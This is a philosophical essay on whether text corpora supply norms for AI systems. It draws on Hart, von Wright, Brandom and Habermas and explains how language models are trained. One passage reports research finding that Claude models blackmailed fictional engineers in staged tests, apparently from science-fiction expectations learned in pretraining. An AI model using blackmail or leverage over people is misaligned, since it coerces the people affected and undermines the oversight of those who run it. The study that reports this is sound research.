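# Text Corpora as a Source of Norms for AI Systems

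## What does it mean to take norms from text?

Taking norms from text means looking in a body of writing for standards of conduct. A norm is a standard by which conduct, speech or inference counts as correct or incorrect, permitted or forbidden. A corpus is a collection of texts used as data. Companies and universities train language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, on some of the largest corpora, which run to trillions of words.

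People use writing to make promises, accuse each other, correct mistakes and plead for leniency, as well as to describe the world. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay on how language models acquire their values, gives the example of excuses. Anyone who offers an excuse admits that a standard applied and that they didn't meet it. A system that learns to produce plausible excuses has therefore had to take account of standards in some way.

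Philosophers had theories about the norms in language well before language models existed. The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment and may or may not be entitled to it. The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas held that people accept certain norms just by arguing with one another. Since 2019, computer scientists have tried a more direct approach, extracting moral judgments from text and from the models themselves. It remains in dispute whether any of this amounts to learning what one ought to do or only to learning how people talk about it.

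### Stating a norm, reporting it, conforming to it

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as a group's social rules about what its members may, must and must not do. They range from the ban on theft to how close people stand in conversation. Many are unwritten, and some are unfair. A person who has adopted a norm uses it both to decide what to do and to judge what others did. For example, someone who accepts that you shouldn't read other people's letters leaves a flatmate's letters unopened, and thinks less of a flatmate who opens someone else's.

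A person can report a norm or conform to it without holding it. A mother who tells her son "You shouldn't read other people's letters" states the norm. A biographer who writes that the family thought it wrong to read other people's letters reports the norm, but may disagree with it. If the son never reads other people's letters only because he can't read handwriting, he merely conforms to the norm.

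The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built much of his theory of law on this difference. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, explains it with Hart's example of men's hats in church. "You ought to take off your hat in church" normally expresses the speaker's own acceptance of the rule. "Episcopalians accept a rule requiring men to take off their hats in church" is a statement of fact that an atheist can make. Acceptance in Hart's sense does not require moral conviction. A judge who applies the law to collect a salary accepts it, so long as he uses it to guide his own conduct and to criticise others.

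Conformity alone does not even show that a rule exists. Hart distinguished rules from habits by how a group treats deviation. Where there is a rule, members criticise those who deviate, regard the criticism as fair, and treat the usual pattern as a standard for everyone. Habits lack these features. People habitually say "um", for example, but as Shapiro remarks, hardly anyone reproaches himself for saying it too seldom.

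How often people do something is also a poor guide to whether they approve of it. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of cheating, which is common but which few people would call permissible. They contrast "People never eat on the bus" with "You should not eat on the bus". Seeing someone eat on the bus would refute only the first sentence. Philosophers call this difference the is-ought gap.

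All this is hard to apply to a corpus because the wording doesn't reveal the speaker's purpose. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, imagines someone who answers a question with "You may park your car in front of my house." The speaker might be granting permission, in which case the words are neither true nor false. Or he might be reporting what the parking regulations allow, in which case his statement could be false. Sometimes a speaker does both at once, as when he reminds someone of an order and also renews it.

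A norm can also be worded as a description. The Finnish constitution had a sentence to the effect that the President assumes office on 1 March after the election, which is a requirement. A program that searched a corpus for "ought" and "must" would miss that sentence. It would pick up "If the hut is to be habitable it ought to be heated", which can be used merely to state a fact about what makes a hut habitable. Von Wright concluded that whether a sentence gives a norm depends only on how it is used, not on how it looks.

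A speaker who says "you should" may not hold the norm. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, discusses an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in which a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." The meat-eater sees nothing wrong with eating it and is speaking from a vegetarian's point of view. Similarly, "You shouldn't read other people's letters" might occur in a corpus as a sincere rebuke, as a hypocrite's line in a novel, or as a historian's paraphrase of an etiquette book. The wording is identical in all three, so any difference has to come from the surrounding text.

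### How developers make a language model

A language model begins as a large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set at random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, training increases the sum, over all positions t, of log P(token t | tokens 1 to t−1).

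After "You shouldn't read other people's", a well-trained model gives high probability to "letters", "mail" and "diaries", and very little to "volcanoes". The training objective measures only how well the model predicts the words, not whether the writer meant the sentence or whether the sentence is right.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents their training in unusual detail. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's pretraining data are synthetic, or generated by software. "Human writing" is therefore only a rough description of what a current model learns from, although the software that generated the synthetic data had itself learned from human writing.

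Pretraining produces a base model. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models, uses the term only for models that have had no further training. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls base models generally unsuited to specific practical uses.

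Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase in between that trains on less data than pretraining, and on more specialised data. *Position* counts it as the last part of pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that frontier models now include the stage, but that developers have published little about how they build it. The K2-Horizon team did publish an account of its midtraining, in which its largest model kept predicting the next token on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data: long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following, and records of software agents at work, laid out as chats.

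Researchers often test base models to see what a system learns from text before anyone trains it to behave as an assistant. These tests are harder to interpret if the base model has been through midtraining like K2-Horizon's, because it has already seen many examples of assistants behaving well.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers may train it on demonstrations of good answers. They may also give it pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjust it towards the preferred one. Or they may let it attempt tasks, have a program score the results, and reinforce whatever scored well, as the K2-Horizon team did for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Norms can also enter at this stage, through people's decisions about which answers are better.

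### Four claims about one sentence

Suppose a corpus contains an advice column, and in it the sentence "You shouldn't read other people's letters", which the columnist means. A person who says that a model can get its norms from such a corpus might have any of four claims in mind:

1. The expression claim: text expresses norms and reasons, and does not merely mention behaviour.
2. The recovery claim: a learner with access only to the text can recover those norms and reasons.
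3. The guidance claim: a system which has recovered norms from text acts on them.
4. The authority claim: a norm's presence in text gives some reason to follow it.

The expression claim is the most modest. The columnist told her readers not to read other people's letters, which is different from reporting that few people do. A text can express a norm even if nobody can work the norm out from it, just as a clay tablet in an unreadable script may be full of laws. In a more ordinary case, a learner learns the sentence but misses the norm. It completes "other people's" with "letters" every time, but misjudges whether the norm covers postcards, e-mail, or the papers of a dead man whose executor has to sort them.

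A system recovers a norm from text if it gets such cases right, roughly as the columnist would, and can give her reason, perhaps that whoever writes a letter chooses who reads it. It could do all this and still not act on the norm. If asked to find a flight confirmation in someone's inbox, it might go through ten years of private correspondence. Many people also know a norm without caring about it, such as a blackmailer who understands better than most why people want their letters left alone.

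If the guidance claim is true, the norm causes the system to open the flight confirmation and leave the rest of the mail alone. Conformity alone doesn't show that a norm guides a system, since software with no access to anyone's mail also conforms perfectly.

Suppose the corpus also contains an old household manual whose author declares that a husband may open his wife's letters but she may not open his. A system could recover this norm too and act on it just as dependably. Guidance would then hold for both norms, but that would not settle whether the manual, or the advice column, gives anyone a reason to comply. Only the authority claim concerns such reasons. Hart's theory doesn't settle the question either. On Shapiro's reading, Hart explained what it is for a group to have a rule and how its members can intelligibly talk of obligations, but did not try to explain why the rule gives them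 reasons to act.

The authority claim does not depend on any machine either, since a promise in a letter may bind its writer even if no one ever digitised the letter.

### Three senses of "source"

Lawyers ran into a similar ambiguity long ago. Pound (1946), in *Sources and Forms of Law*, counted five meanings of "source of law" in the legal literature. He thought the jurist E. C. Clark had shown how to resolve the ambiguity by asking where legal precepts get their binding force, what fixed their content, and where one looks them up. In the case of the English rules on crossed cheques, businessmen's usage supplied the content, the courts and later Parliament gave it legal force, and lawyers look the rules up in a statute, the Bills of Exchange Act 1882.

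Text can be a source of norms in three senses. First, it can be a cause, in that a language model has certain dispositions because developers trained it on particular documents, and would have had others if they had used different ones. Second, text can be evidence of what the norms are. For example, letter-writing manuals can help someone learn about privacy norms in 1890, whether or not any model is ever trained on them. Third, text can be a source of authority, meaning that a norm deserves to be followed because it is in the text or because of how it got there.

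A text can be a source in one of these senses and not in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why some of Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers in staged tests. They think the models fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a plot, and that these expectations most likely came from science fiction. If they are right, the stories were a cause of the blackmail, but they were hardly evidence that the novelists thought machines ought to blackmail people.

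Some texts help create norms in their original setting. Von Wright pointed out that a regulation comes into existence partly by being promulgated, much as a promise is made partly by saying "I promise." Whether a copy of the regulation in a training corpus retains any of this role is a further question. Pound tells of a lawyer who grew so tired of judges relying on textbooks that he asked the court whether a statute had made one of them an authority. One could also ask whether anything has made a web crawl an authority.

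### Why the question arose, and what hangs on it

Earlier work in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral conduct into machines, relied heavily on people writing rules by hand. In 2022, Olson and Forbus cited the view that this is not feasible for social norms, which change and depend on context. Their program learned from English sentences, turning each into a frame with slots for the behaviour, its context, how permissible it is and how often it occurs. It represented eating on a bus, for instance, as something people need not do and rarely do. But the designers had fixed the slots, their permitted values and the rules for filling them in advance, and a human teacher still had to supply the sentences.

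In pretraining, nobody enters norms one at a time. Before a developer first gives the model an instruction, the model has processed more argument about right and wrong than a person could read in a lifetime. Developers also write norms down. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its models, mostly through explanation and judgment rather than strict rules. These written norms still depend on the corpus for their vocabulary. Askell and Carlsmith use words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude, having trained on human text, to reason with human concepts by default.

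If recovery holds but guidance fails, a developer has a model that can explain why people leave letters alone, but needs some other way to make the model leave them alone. If guidance also holds, developers can shape a model's conduct by choosing its training documents, and it matters a good deal who chooses them and whose writing never reached the web. Kutasov and colleagues already train models on stories about well-behaved AIs for this purpose. Some writers expect ordinary pretraining to produce much of the desired conduct on its own, a view called "alignment by default".

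When someone objects to a model's verdict, a developer can reply that the model learned it from human writing. That explains where the verdict came from, but it begins to justify the verdict only if the authority claim is true. Otherwise, the developer has to find a justification elsewhere.

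## What normative content does an utterance carry, on Brandom's account?

Robert Brandom holds that to assert anything is to do something that other people can assess as correct or incorrect and ask reasons for. This applies both to sentences in a corpus that plainly express norms, such as a columnist's sincere "You shouldn't read other people's letters", and to those that seem only to report facts, such as "My car broke down".

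Brandom built on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, his former colleague at the University of Pittsburgh. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that saying someone knows something places that person in the space of reasons, where people justify what they say and ask others to do the same. It does not describe the person's state, as saying they have a fever would.

A parrot can learn to squawk "The swatch is red" whenever it sees a red piece of cloth. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, a chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom denies that the parrot has asserted anything, because it doesn't understand what the assertion would commit it to, for instance that the swatch is coloured and not green.

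Brandom set out a general theory called normative pragmatics in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Pragmatics is the study of what people do with language, as opposed to what their words mean. Brandom writes in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018) that a speaker who makes a claim commits himself to it. To understand the speaker, others have to know what he has committed himself to, what would entitle him to it and what is incompatible with it.

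Some philosophers, including behaviourists in the tradition of W. V. O. Quine, want to describe speech purely as utterances and dispositions to utter, without normative words like "correctly" and "incorrectly". Brandom rejects the idea that they study how people actually talk while he studies how people ought to talk. He points out that people actually use words both correctly and incorrectly. Brandom and these philosophers disagree about whether a theorist may use such normative words to describe what people did.

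### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

A commitment, in Brandom's sense, is what a speaker becomes answerable for by saying something. Someone who says "The swatch is red" is committed to its being red and also to its being coloured, whether or not she has thought of that. Brandom argues that making claims would be pointless if they never had consequences for what else one should say. He allows for the occasional belief from which nothing follows, such as that cows look goofy, but thinks that a person's beliefs could not all be like that.

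An entitlement is a speaker's standing justification for a commitment. Brandom needs this second status because asking for reasons would be pointless if nobody could lack them. Someone who guesses the colour of a swatch in a sealed envelope is as committed to her claim as someone who has looked inside, but is not entitled to it.

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, sets out three relations between claims that Brandom defines in terms of these statuses:

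- An inference from p to q preserves commitment if anyone committed to p counts as committed to q. The inference from "The swatch is red" to "The swatch is coloured" does this.
- An inference from p to q preserves entitlement if anyone entitled to p counts as entitled to q, unless something defeats it. An example is the inference from "The swatch has hung in a sunny window for years" to "The swatch has faded".
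- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green".

People can make two incompatible claims, and they often do. On Brandom's account, someone who does this is committed to both claims and entitled to neither.

Brandom also derives a kind of entailment from incompatibility. A claim p entails a claim q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. For example, everything incompatible with "The swatch is red" is also incompatible with "The swatch is scarlet", so being scarlet entails being red.

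These relations hold because of what the words mean, whatever the logical form of the sentences. *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms* (Wu, 2022) gives the example of inferring "Jones is shorter than Jane" from "Jane is taller than Jones". Brandom calls this a material inference. Sellars held that people who understand the words can already tell that ordinary reasoning such as "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" is good. He resisted the view, which a logician might take, that such inferences lack a premise. In the Jones example, the premise would be "If Jane is taller than Jones, then Jones is shorter than Jane".

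### Keeping score on a borrowed ladder

Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. In the simplest version, as MacFarlane describes it, each speaker keeps a list of the claims every other speaker is committed to and stars those that the other speaker is entitled to. An assertion goes on the list together with its consequences, and normally gets a star by default. A challenge removes the star until the speaker who made the assertion gives a reason or defers to someone else. A retraction removes the claim, along with anything listed only because of it.

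Suppose Sam borrowed a ladder from Nora on Monday and told her he would return it by Friday. When they meet on Sunday, it is still in his garage. The score begins with one entry, Sam's commitment to return the ladder by Friday. The simplest version of the game doesn't include promises and excuses, but they change the score in much the same way.

| Utterance | What the speaker undertakes | What the speaker challenges | What the speaker excuses or concedes |
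|---|---|---|---|
| "You said you'd return the ladder by Friday." (Nora) | That Sam said so | Sam's entitlement to still have the ladder | Nothing |
| "My car broke down." (Sam) | That his car broke down | Nothing | Concedes that he said it, and excuses the missed deadline |
| "You could have called." (Nora) | That Sam was able to call | Sam's entitlement to have kept silent | Lets the excuse for the missed deadline stand |

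Taken word for word, Nora's opening line only reports what Sam said. She is answerable for its accuracy and would have to defend it if Sam replied "I said Sunday". But both of them know that the ladder isn't back, so the line is also a complaint, and Sam now owes her an explanation as well as the ladder's return.

Sam doesn't deny having said it. Nora can hold him to that for the rest of the conversation, and if he later says he never mentioned Friday, he is going back on what he has already accepted. He also commits himself to a new claim, that his car broke down, and Nora could ask to see the garage bill. He relies on two unstated material inferences: that a man whose car has broken down can't transport a ladder, and that he isn't to blame for breaking a promise he couldn't keep. The excuse doesn't cancel the promise altogether, since he still has to return the ladder.

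With "You could have called", Nora drops the matter of Friday. She may privately doubt the story about the car, but she hasn't challenged it. She now complains that Sam didn't tell her he would be late, and his excuse doesn't cover that, because he could have phoned even with a broken car. The complaint makes sense only if a borrower who is going to be late ought to warn the lender, a norm that neither of them has stated. Sam can accept the norm and apologise, offer a further excuse, perhaps that his phone was in the car when the garage towed it away, or reject the norm and say that returning a ladder late doesn't require a phone call.

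If he rejects it, he and Nora will disagree about the score, because she will still count him as having something to answer for and he won't. On Brandom's account, each speaker keeps score from their own point of view and can criticise how others keep it, but there is no official score to settle the disagreement.

### Why norms are neither rules nor regularities

Nora and Sam can disagree about whether he should have called, so there must be something for them to be right or wrong about. Brandom argues against two accounts of what that is.

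Regulism is the view that norms are at bottom explicit rules. On this view, what Sam did was wrong because it broke a rule such as "Borrowers who will be late must warn the lender". Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Brandom objects that people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. For example, it is unclear whether Sam would have complied by e-mailing an address that Nora never checks. One could add a second rule, that a warning counts only if the lender is likely to see it in time. But people can misapply that rule too, and would need a third to define "likely" and "in time". If every correct application required a further rule, nobody could ever apply the first one. At some point people must be able to apply a rule correctly in practice, without relying on another rule. Brandom concludes that norms implicit in what people do come before norms explicit in rules.

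Regularism identifies norms with regularities, so the correct thing to do is whatever people regularly do. This avoids the regress, because a regularity can exist without anyone interpreting it. Brandom objects that there are too many regularities. He calls this the gerrymandering problem, after drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants.

Suppose an observer records every loan in a village for a year. In all forty, the borrower returns the item by the agreed day. The following January, someone keeps a ladder a week too long. This deviates from the regularity "Borrowers return things by the agreed day". But it conforms to "Borrowers return things by the agreed day until the end of the year, and after that whenever they like", which fits the forty loans just as well. If nobody borrowed a ladder during the year, it also conforms to a regularity with an exception for ladders.

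Whatever the borrower does, the observer can find a regularity that he has followed. If ten more loans take place, and each item may come back on time or late, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible outcomes, and each fits some pattern that also fits the first forty loans perfectly. A few late returns among the original forty wouldn't help, because a record of what people did doesn't mark any of it as an error. The observer could count the late returns as mistakes, but could equally well describe a more complicated pattern that includes them.

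Choosing the simplest pattern that fits people's past behaviour is a good way to predict what they will do, but the correct thing to do isn't always the simplest continuation of what they have done. A child who says "goed" follows a simpler pattern than an adult who says "went". Appealing to people's dispositions instead raises another difficulty, because if a person's dispositions determined what was correct for him, he could never be disposed to make a mistake. The same would be true of a whole community.

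A corpus is also a finite record of behaviour, even at fifteen trillion tokens. Many people write "could of" where they should write "could have", and training a model on their text rewards it for predicting "of" in those places. Countless ways of continuing the record fit it, and the model ends up with one of them, partly because of its design and partly because of the text. That continuation may well be an excellent guess at what competent speakers would accept. The gerrymandering argument is compatible with learners guessing well, as children mostly do from far smaller samples. It concerns what makes a guess right, which can't be its fit with the record, because wrong guesses fit the record too.

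A better defence of the corpus is that it contains corrections and sanctions as well as plain behaviour. These include teachers' comments, hostile reviews, court judgments and complaints like Nora's. H. L. A. Hart used this kind of evidence to distinguish rules from habits, and it rules out a great deal. If people often correct "could of" to "could have" and hardly ever do the reverse, "could of" is probably a mistake, however common it is.

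Still, corrections are also things people do, and a corpus contains only finitely many. Three complaints about late returns fit both "People object to lateness" and "People object to lateness until the end of the year". Corrections can be mistaken, too. Generations of teachers told children never to split an infinitive, but modern usage guides mostly accept split infinitives. Telling good corrections from bad ones requires a standard, which a count of corrections doesn't provide.

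It can even be hard to tell what counts as a correction. Brandom imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a particular kind of leaf. Anyone who enters without one loses the right to attend a festival, and if he turns up anyway, the others beat him with sticks. *Games and Workshops* (2010), a critique of Brandom, points out that an observer couldn't identify the beating as a sanction without knowing something about the community's norms, because at some Shi'a festivals beating with sticks can be a way of treating behaviour as correct. Written sanctions are no easier to identify, since "Nice work, Sam" might be praise or a rebuke.

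Brandom considers a version of the story without any beating, where the only sanction is losing some further entitlement, so every sanction depends on further norms. He himself holds that norms depend on people treating one another as committed and entitled, and that they can do this well or badly. If he is right, corrections in a corpus are much better evidence of a norm than frequency is, but only for an interpreter who can already recognise a correction and has some sense of when one is appropriate.

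### How "if" and "ought" put norms into words

People can hold each other to a norm long before anyone states it. According to Brandom's logical expressivism, the function of certain words is to make such norms explicit. His main example is "if". Speakers who lack the word can endorse an inference by making it or by letting others make it, but "if" allows them to say that the inference is good, which others can then dispute.

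"Ought" plays a similar role in reasoning that ends in action. A bank employee might think, "I'm going to work at the bank, so I'll wear a tie." On Brandom's view, someone who says "Bank employees ought to wear ties" endorses this pattern of reasoning rather than describing a further fact about banks. In the ladder exchange, Nora would need the word only if Sam asked her what was wrong with not calling. She might then say, "If you're going to be late, you ought to let me know." Until then, they rely on the norm without using any of the usual normative words.

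Brandom and Ulf Hlobil developed this view formally in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). Horty (2026), reviewing the book, explains that on Brandom's approach sentences get their meanings from a social practice in which opponents can challenge a claim with reasons against it. Hlobil and Brandom call the underlying connections between claims "reason relations." The relation is implication if one claim is a reason for another, and incompatibility if it is a reason against it.

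In the simplest model in *Reasoning and Representing* (Brandom 2025), speakers express that they accept or reject sentences by asserting or denying them. A set of premises Γ implies a conclusion A, written Γ |~ A, if it is incoherent to accept everything in Γ and reject A. The right-hand side can also be a set of sentences, in which case the implication holds if it is incoherent to accept everything on the left and reject everything on the right.

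Most logics assume that a further premise can never spoil a good inference, a property known as monotonicity. It holds in mathematics, but it fails for Sam's excuse:

1. Sam's car broke down on Friday. So he couldn't return the ladder that day.
2. Sam's car broke down on Friday, and he lives next door to Nora. So he couldn't return the ladder that day.
3. Sam's car broke down on Friday, he lives next door to Nora, and he had a broken leg. So he couldn't return the ladder that day.

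The first inference is good, but adding the premise about living next door defeats it, and then adding the broken leg restores it. If C stands for the car, N for next door, L for the leg and R for the conclusion, then C |~ R holds; C, N |~ R fails; and C, N, L |~ R holds.

Hlobil and Brandom accept the first inference as it stands and treat it as open to defeat by further information. A traditional logician could say instead that the inference was incomplete, because it relied on the unstated premise that Sam lives too far away to carry a ladder. But then the logician would also have to state that Sam had no second car, that no friend offered to drive him, and so on without end.

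They then introduce logical words through rules that leave the existing reason relations unchanged. For the conditional, Γ |~ (if P then Q) holds exactly when Γ, P |~ Q holds. For negation, Γ |~ not-P holds exactly when it is incoherent to accept P along with everything in Γ. "If Sam's car broke down, he couldn't return the ladder" is therefore a good conclusion until one adds that he lives next door. The resulting logic still validates every classical tautology.

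Even a small vocabulary has a huge number of possible reason relations. With n sentences there are 2ⁿ possible sets of premises and 2ⁿ possible sets of conclusions, which makes 4ⁿ candidate implications. Three sentences give 64, and twenty give more than a trillion. About 3.5 billion of those remain after excluding the trivial cases, where the same sentence is both a premise and a conclusion. Nobody writes all of these down, so anyone who learns a practice from text has to work out most of its reason relations from a small sample.

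### Is the score made of norms?

MacFarlane doubts that Brandom's relations are norms for reasoning. Suppose Sam says that his car was out of action all weekend. This commits him to the claim that it wasn't at the supermarket on Saturday, but Nora is sure she saw it there. It doesn't follow that Sam should conclude that Nora saw another car, since perhaps he should withdraw his story instead. MacFarlane takes this point from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, and argues that Brandom's relations govern how a scorekeeper should update the list, but not what anyone should infer.

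MacFarlane also finds it obscure what commitment to a claim is. Everyone understands an obligation to pay taxes, but it's unclear what an obligation to the claim that frogs are amphibians would be. It can't be an obligation to assert everything that follows from the claim, because infinitely many things do. He compares commitment to a strike in baseball. Three strikes oblige a batter to give up his turn, but a strike isn't itself an obligation. Brandom's scorekeepers could play the same game by writing sentences in a red column and a yellow column, without ever using the words "commitment" and "entitlement". *Making ‘Reasons’ Explicit* also questions Brandom's official normative account of inferential relations, though it doesn't object to giving a normative account of them.

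Brandom has since adopted Harman's distinction. His 2025 lectures at Lund University begin with Harman's remark that "There is no such thing as deductive inference", and the second lecture, *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (2025), separates reason relations from the practice of inferring. On this version, Sam can't coherently accept his story and reject its consequence, but he can decide, based on the evidence, which of the two to change his mind about.

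The coloured columns are less of a threat than they seem, because MacFarlane himself describes a sentence that is in a player's red column but missing from the yellow one as grounds for sanction. There is still a norm about when one player may reproach another, and Nora keeps score of Sam in order to apply it. MacFarlane's remaining worry is that the account is circular, since Brandom explains commitment by what others may do to a speaker who lacks entitlement, but entitlement is one of the notions he has to explain. This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning built from norms alone, but it matters much less to the question of whether ordinary utterances carry norms.

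*Games and Workshops* objects to comparing language with games. A chess bishop moves diagonally because players treat only diagonal moves as legal, and they couldn't all be wrong about this. But people use hammers to build things, so one community's way of hammering can be worse than another's even if everyone there approves of it. The essay argues that language is more like a carpenter's workshop than like chess, and that a creature without purposes of its own couldn't even tell which performances its fellows treat as correct. The norm about calling fits this view well. Lenders want a warning so that they can make other plans, and a village without the norm would manage its ladders badly.

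Brandom can answer part of this. He doesn't think a claim is true whenever the community accepts it. "No speakers ever existed" is incompatible with "Someone is entitled to say that the swatch is red", but not with "The swatch is red". The two claims about the swatch therefore differ in content, and "The swatch is red" isn't about anybody's attitudes. Brandom acknowledges in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* that Habermas was sceptical of his account of objectivity. But even if Brandom's argument works, it shows only that a whole community can be wrong about a swatch. It doesn't show that norms of speech are independent of people's purposes in speaking, and on that point the essay has the better case.

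### Utterances and strings

These critics' objections don't undermine the claim that text expresses norms. *Games and Workshops* agrees with Brandom that there would be no assertions unless people treated some performances as proper and others as improper. MacFarlane argues that one can accept a close connection between meaning and correct use and still explain meaning in terms of truth. So that claim doesn't depend on the more ambitious parts of Brandom's theory.

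If Brandom is right about assertion, the claim also applies to far more of a corpus than the sentences containing "should". Nora and Sam rely on the norms that people should keep their word and that an excuse covers only what it explains, as well as the norm about calling, without stating any of them. Those norms are in the exchange whether or not a system trained on it can undertake commitments of its own.

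However, the norms attach to the utterance, which is something a person said to someone on a particular occasion, and not to the string of characters. A designer who types "My car broke down" to try out a font hasn't made an excuse. A novelist who gives the line to a character takes on no commitment about any car, although readers will keep score for the character and notice if he drives to work in the next chapter. A corpus preserves the strings but only some of the occasions. For example, the three lines about the ladder don't mention that it was still in Sam's garage on Sunday, and a reader who didn't know this could take Nora's first line for a friendly reminder.

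## Does arguing itself commit speakers to norms, as Habermas held?

Brandom's theory concerns the commitments a speaker takes on by making a particular claim. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) held that anyone who argues, on any subject, also accepts certain norms of fair discussion and can't consistently reject them while still arguing. He also hoped to derive from these norms a test for moral norms in general. He had a much better case for the norms of discussion than for deriving a moral test from them.

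### A glass of water

Habermas called his theory of language formal pragmatics. In it, he tried to state the rules that competent speakers follow without being able to recite them, as a grammarian does for sentences. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the theory's basic principle, which is that a hearer understands an utterance if she knows what kinds of reasons the speaker could offer for accepting it. When people speak, they raise validity claims, which are claims to truth, rightness or sincerity that they may have to defend. "Valid" has a broader meaning here than in logic and describes a claim that deserves the hearer's acceptance because it is true or otherwise justified.

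In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas imagines a professor who asks someone in his seminar to bring him a glass of water. She could refuse on any of three grounds:

- She could deny that what the request assumes is true, because the nearest tap is so far away that she couldn't get back before the end.
- She could deny that the request is right, because she isn't his servant.
- She could deny that it is sincere, because he isn't thirsty and only wants to make her look small in front of the others.

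The professor would need a different reply to each objection. He could point out a tap next door, or argue that people in a seminar do small favours for whoever is speaking. But if she doubts that he is thirsty, arguing won't help him much, and he would do better to show it by drinking the water. Habermas thought people judge sincerity by comparing words with behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a son who claims to care deeply about his parents but never pays them any attention.

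It is less clear why there should be exactly three grounds. Habermas argued that a hearer can always reject an utterance on any of these three grounds, but according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jürgen Habermas*, this assumes what he needed to prove. The philosopher Andreas Dorschel pointed out that people also object to an utterance's volume or style. Joseph Heath, another critic, argued that perhaps only the claim to truth belongs to an utterance's meaning. The student, for example, can understand the request without knowing what would justify it.

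Heath seems right about understanding. But once the student has understood the request, she can still ask what gives the professor the right to make it, and if he answers, he accepts that she may ask. Unstated norms also get into a corpus through sentences like "I'm not your servant."

### Agreement and influence

Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an agreement they each find reasonable, from strategic action, in which they try to influence others to get what they already want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates this with a snowed-in country road. Neighbours who talk it over and agree to take turns clearing the road act communicatively. A rich recluse who gets it cleared by phoning the mayor and hinting that he may withhold a campaign donation acts strategically. Habermas didn't think strategic action was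 always bad, and he thought a modern society couldn't manage without markets, where people expect each other to act strategically.

Habermas thought that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones. A lie, for example, works only if the hearer takes it for an honest statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators agree that his arguments failed to establish this dependence. Some think that communicative uses depend on strategic ones instead. Heath partly supports Habermas with a separate argument that strategic action alone can't account for the use of language.

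Whoever is right, the distinction is hard to apply to a corpus because the wording doesn't reveal the speaker's purpose. "It would be fairest if we took turns" could be an honest proposal or a manipulative one from a man who owns the shortest stretch of road. Manipulative text can still be informative about norms. The man appeals to fairness because he expects his neighbours to care about it.

### What people presuppose when they argue

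When people can't settle a disagreement in passing, they may start to examine the disputed claim itself. Habermas called this discourse. He held that participants in a discourse have to presuppose four things:

1. The discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
2. Everyone has an equal chance to speak.
3. Participants say what they honestly think, and deceive neither the others nor themselves.
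4. Only reasons move people to agree, not threats or inducements.

Real discussions rarely meet these conditions, and nobody could ever be certain that one had. Habermas knew this. He originally called the conditions an "ideal speech situation", but later came to dislike the phrase because it suggested a state that real discussions should try to approach. The presuppositions matter because people may rely on the result of a discussion only until they find that the discussion violated one of them. Suppose a parish meeting agrees to close a footpath, and people then learn that nobody told the households at the far end about the meeting. Even those who wanted the path closed now have a reason to reopen the question.

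Habermas used the charge of performative contradiction to show that speakers can't avoid these presuppositions. A speaker commits one when what he says conflicts with what he must presuppose to say it. "I do not exist" is a simple case. Habermas's own example is roughly "Having silenced A, B and C, we convinced ourselves that the norm was justified." The speaker claims the authority of a fair discussion while admitting that there wasn't one.

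A moral sceptic who argues that no norm is binding is open to the same charge, since he relies on norms of argument to make his case. Karl-Otto Apel, from whom Habermas took much of this strategy, thought it gave ethics a foundation beyond dispute. He defends this view in an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990), *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*. Habermas claimed less. He regarded formal pragmatics as a hypothesis about what speakers know how to do, and thought further evidence could overturn it.

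The sceptic could also refuse to argue. Habermas's answer was that people can't live together without talking, and so can't avoid argument forever. But they can avoid a particular argument. A landlord who evicts a tenant without giving a reason contradicts nothing he has said. Another landlord might hear his tenant out, answer her honestly, and evict her anyway, which may be unjust but doesn't break any of the four rules.

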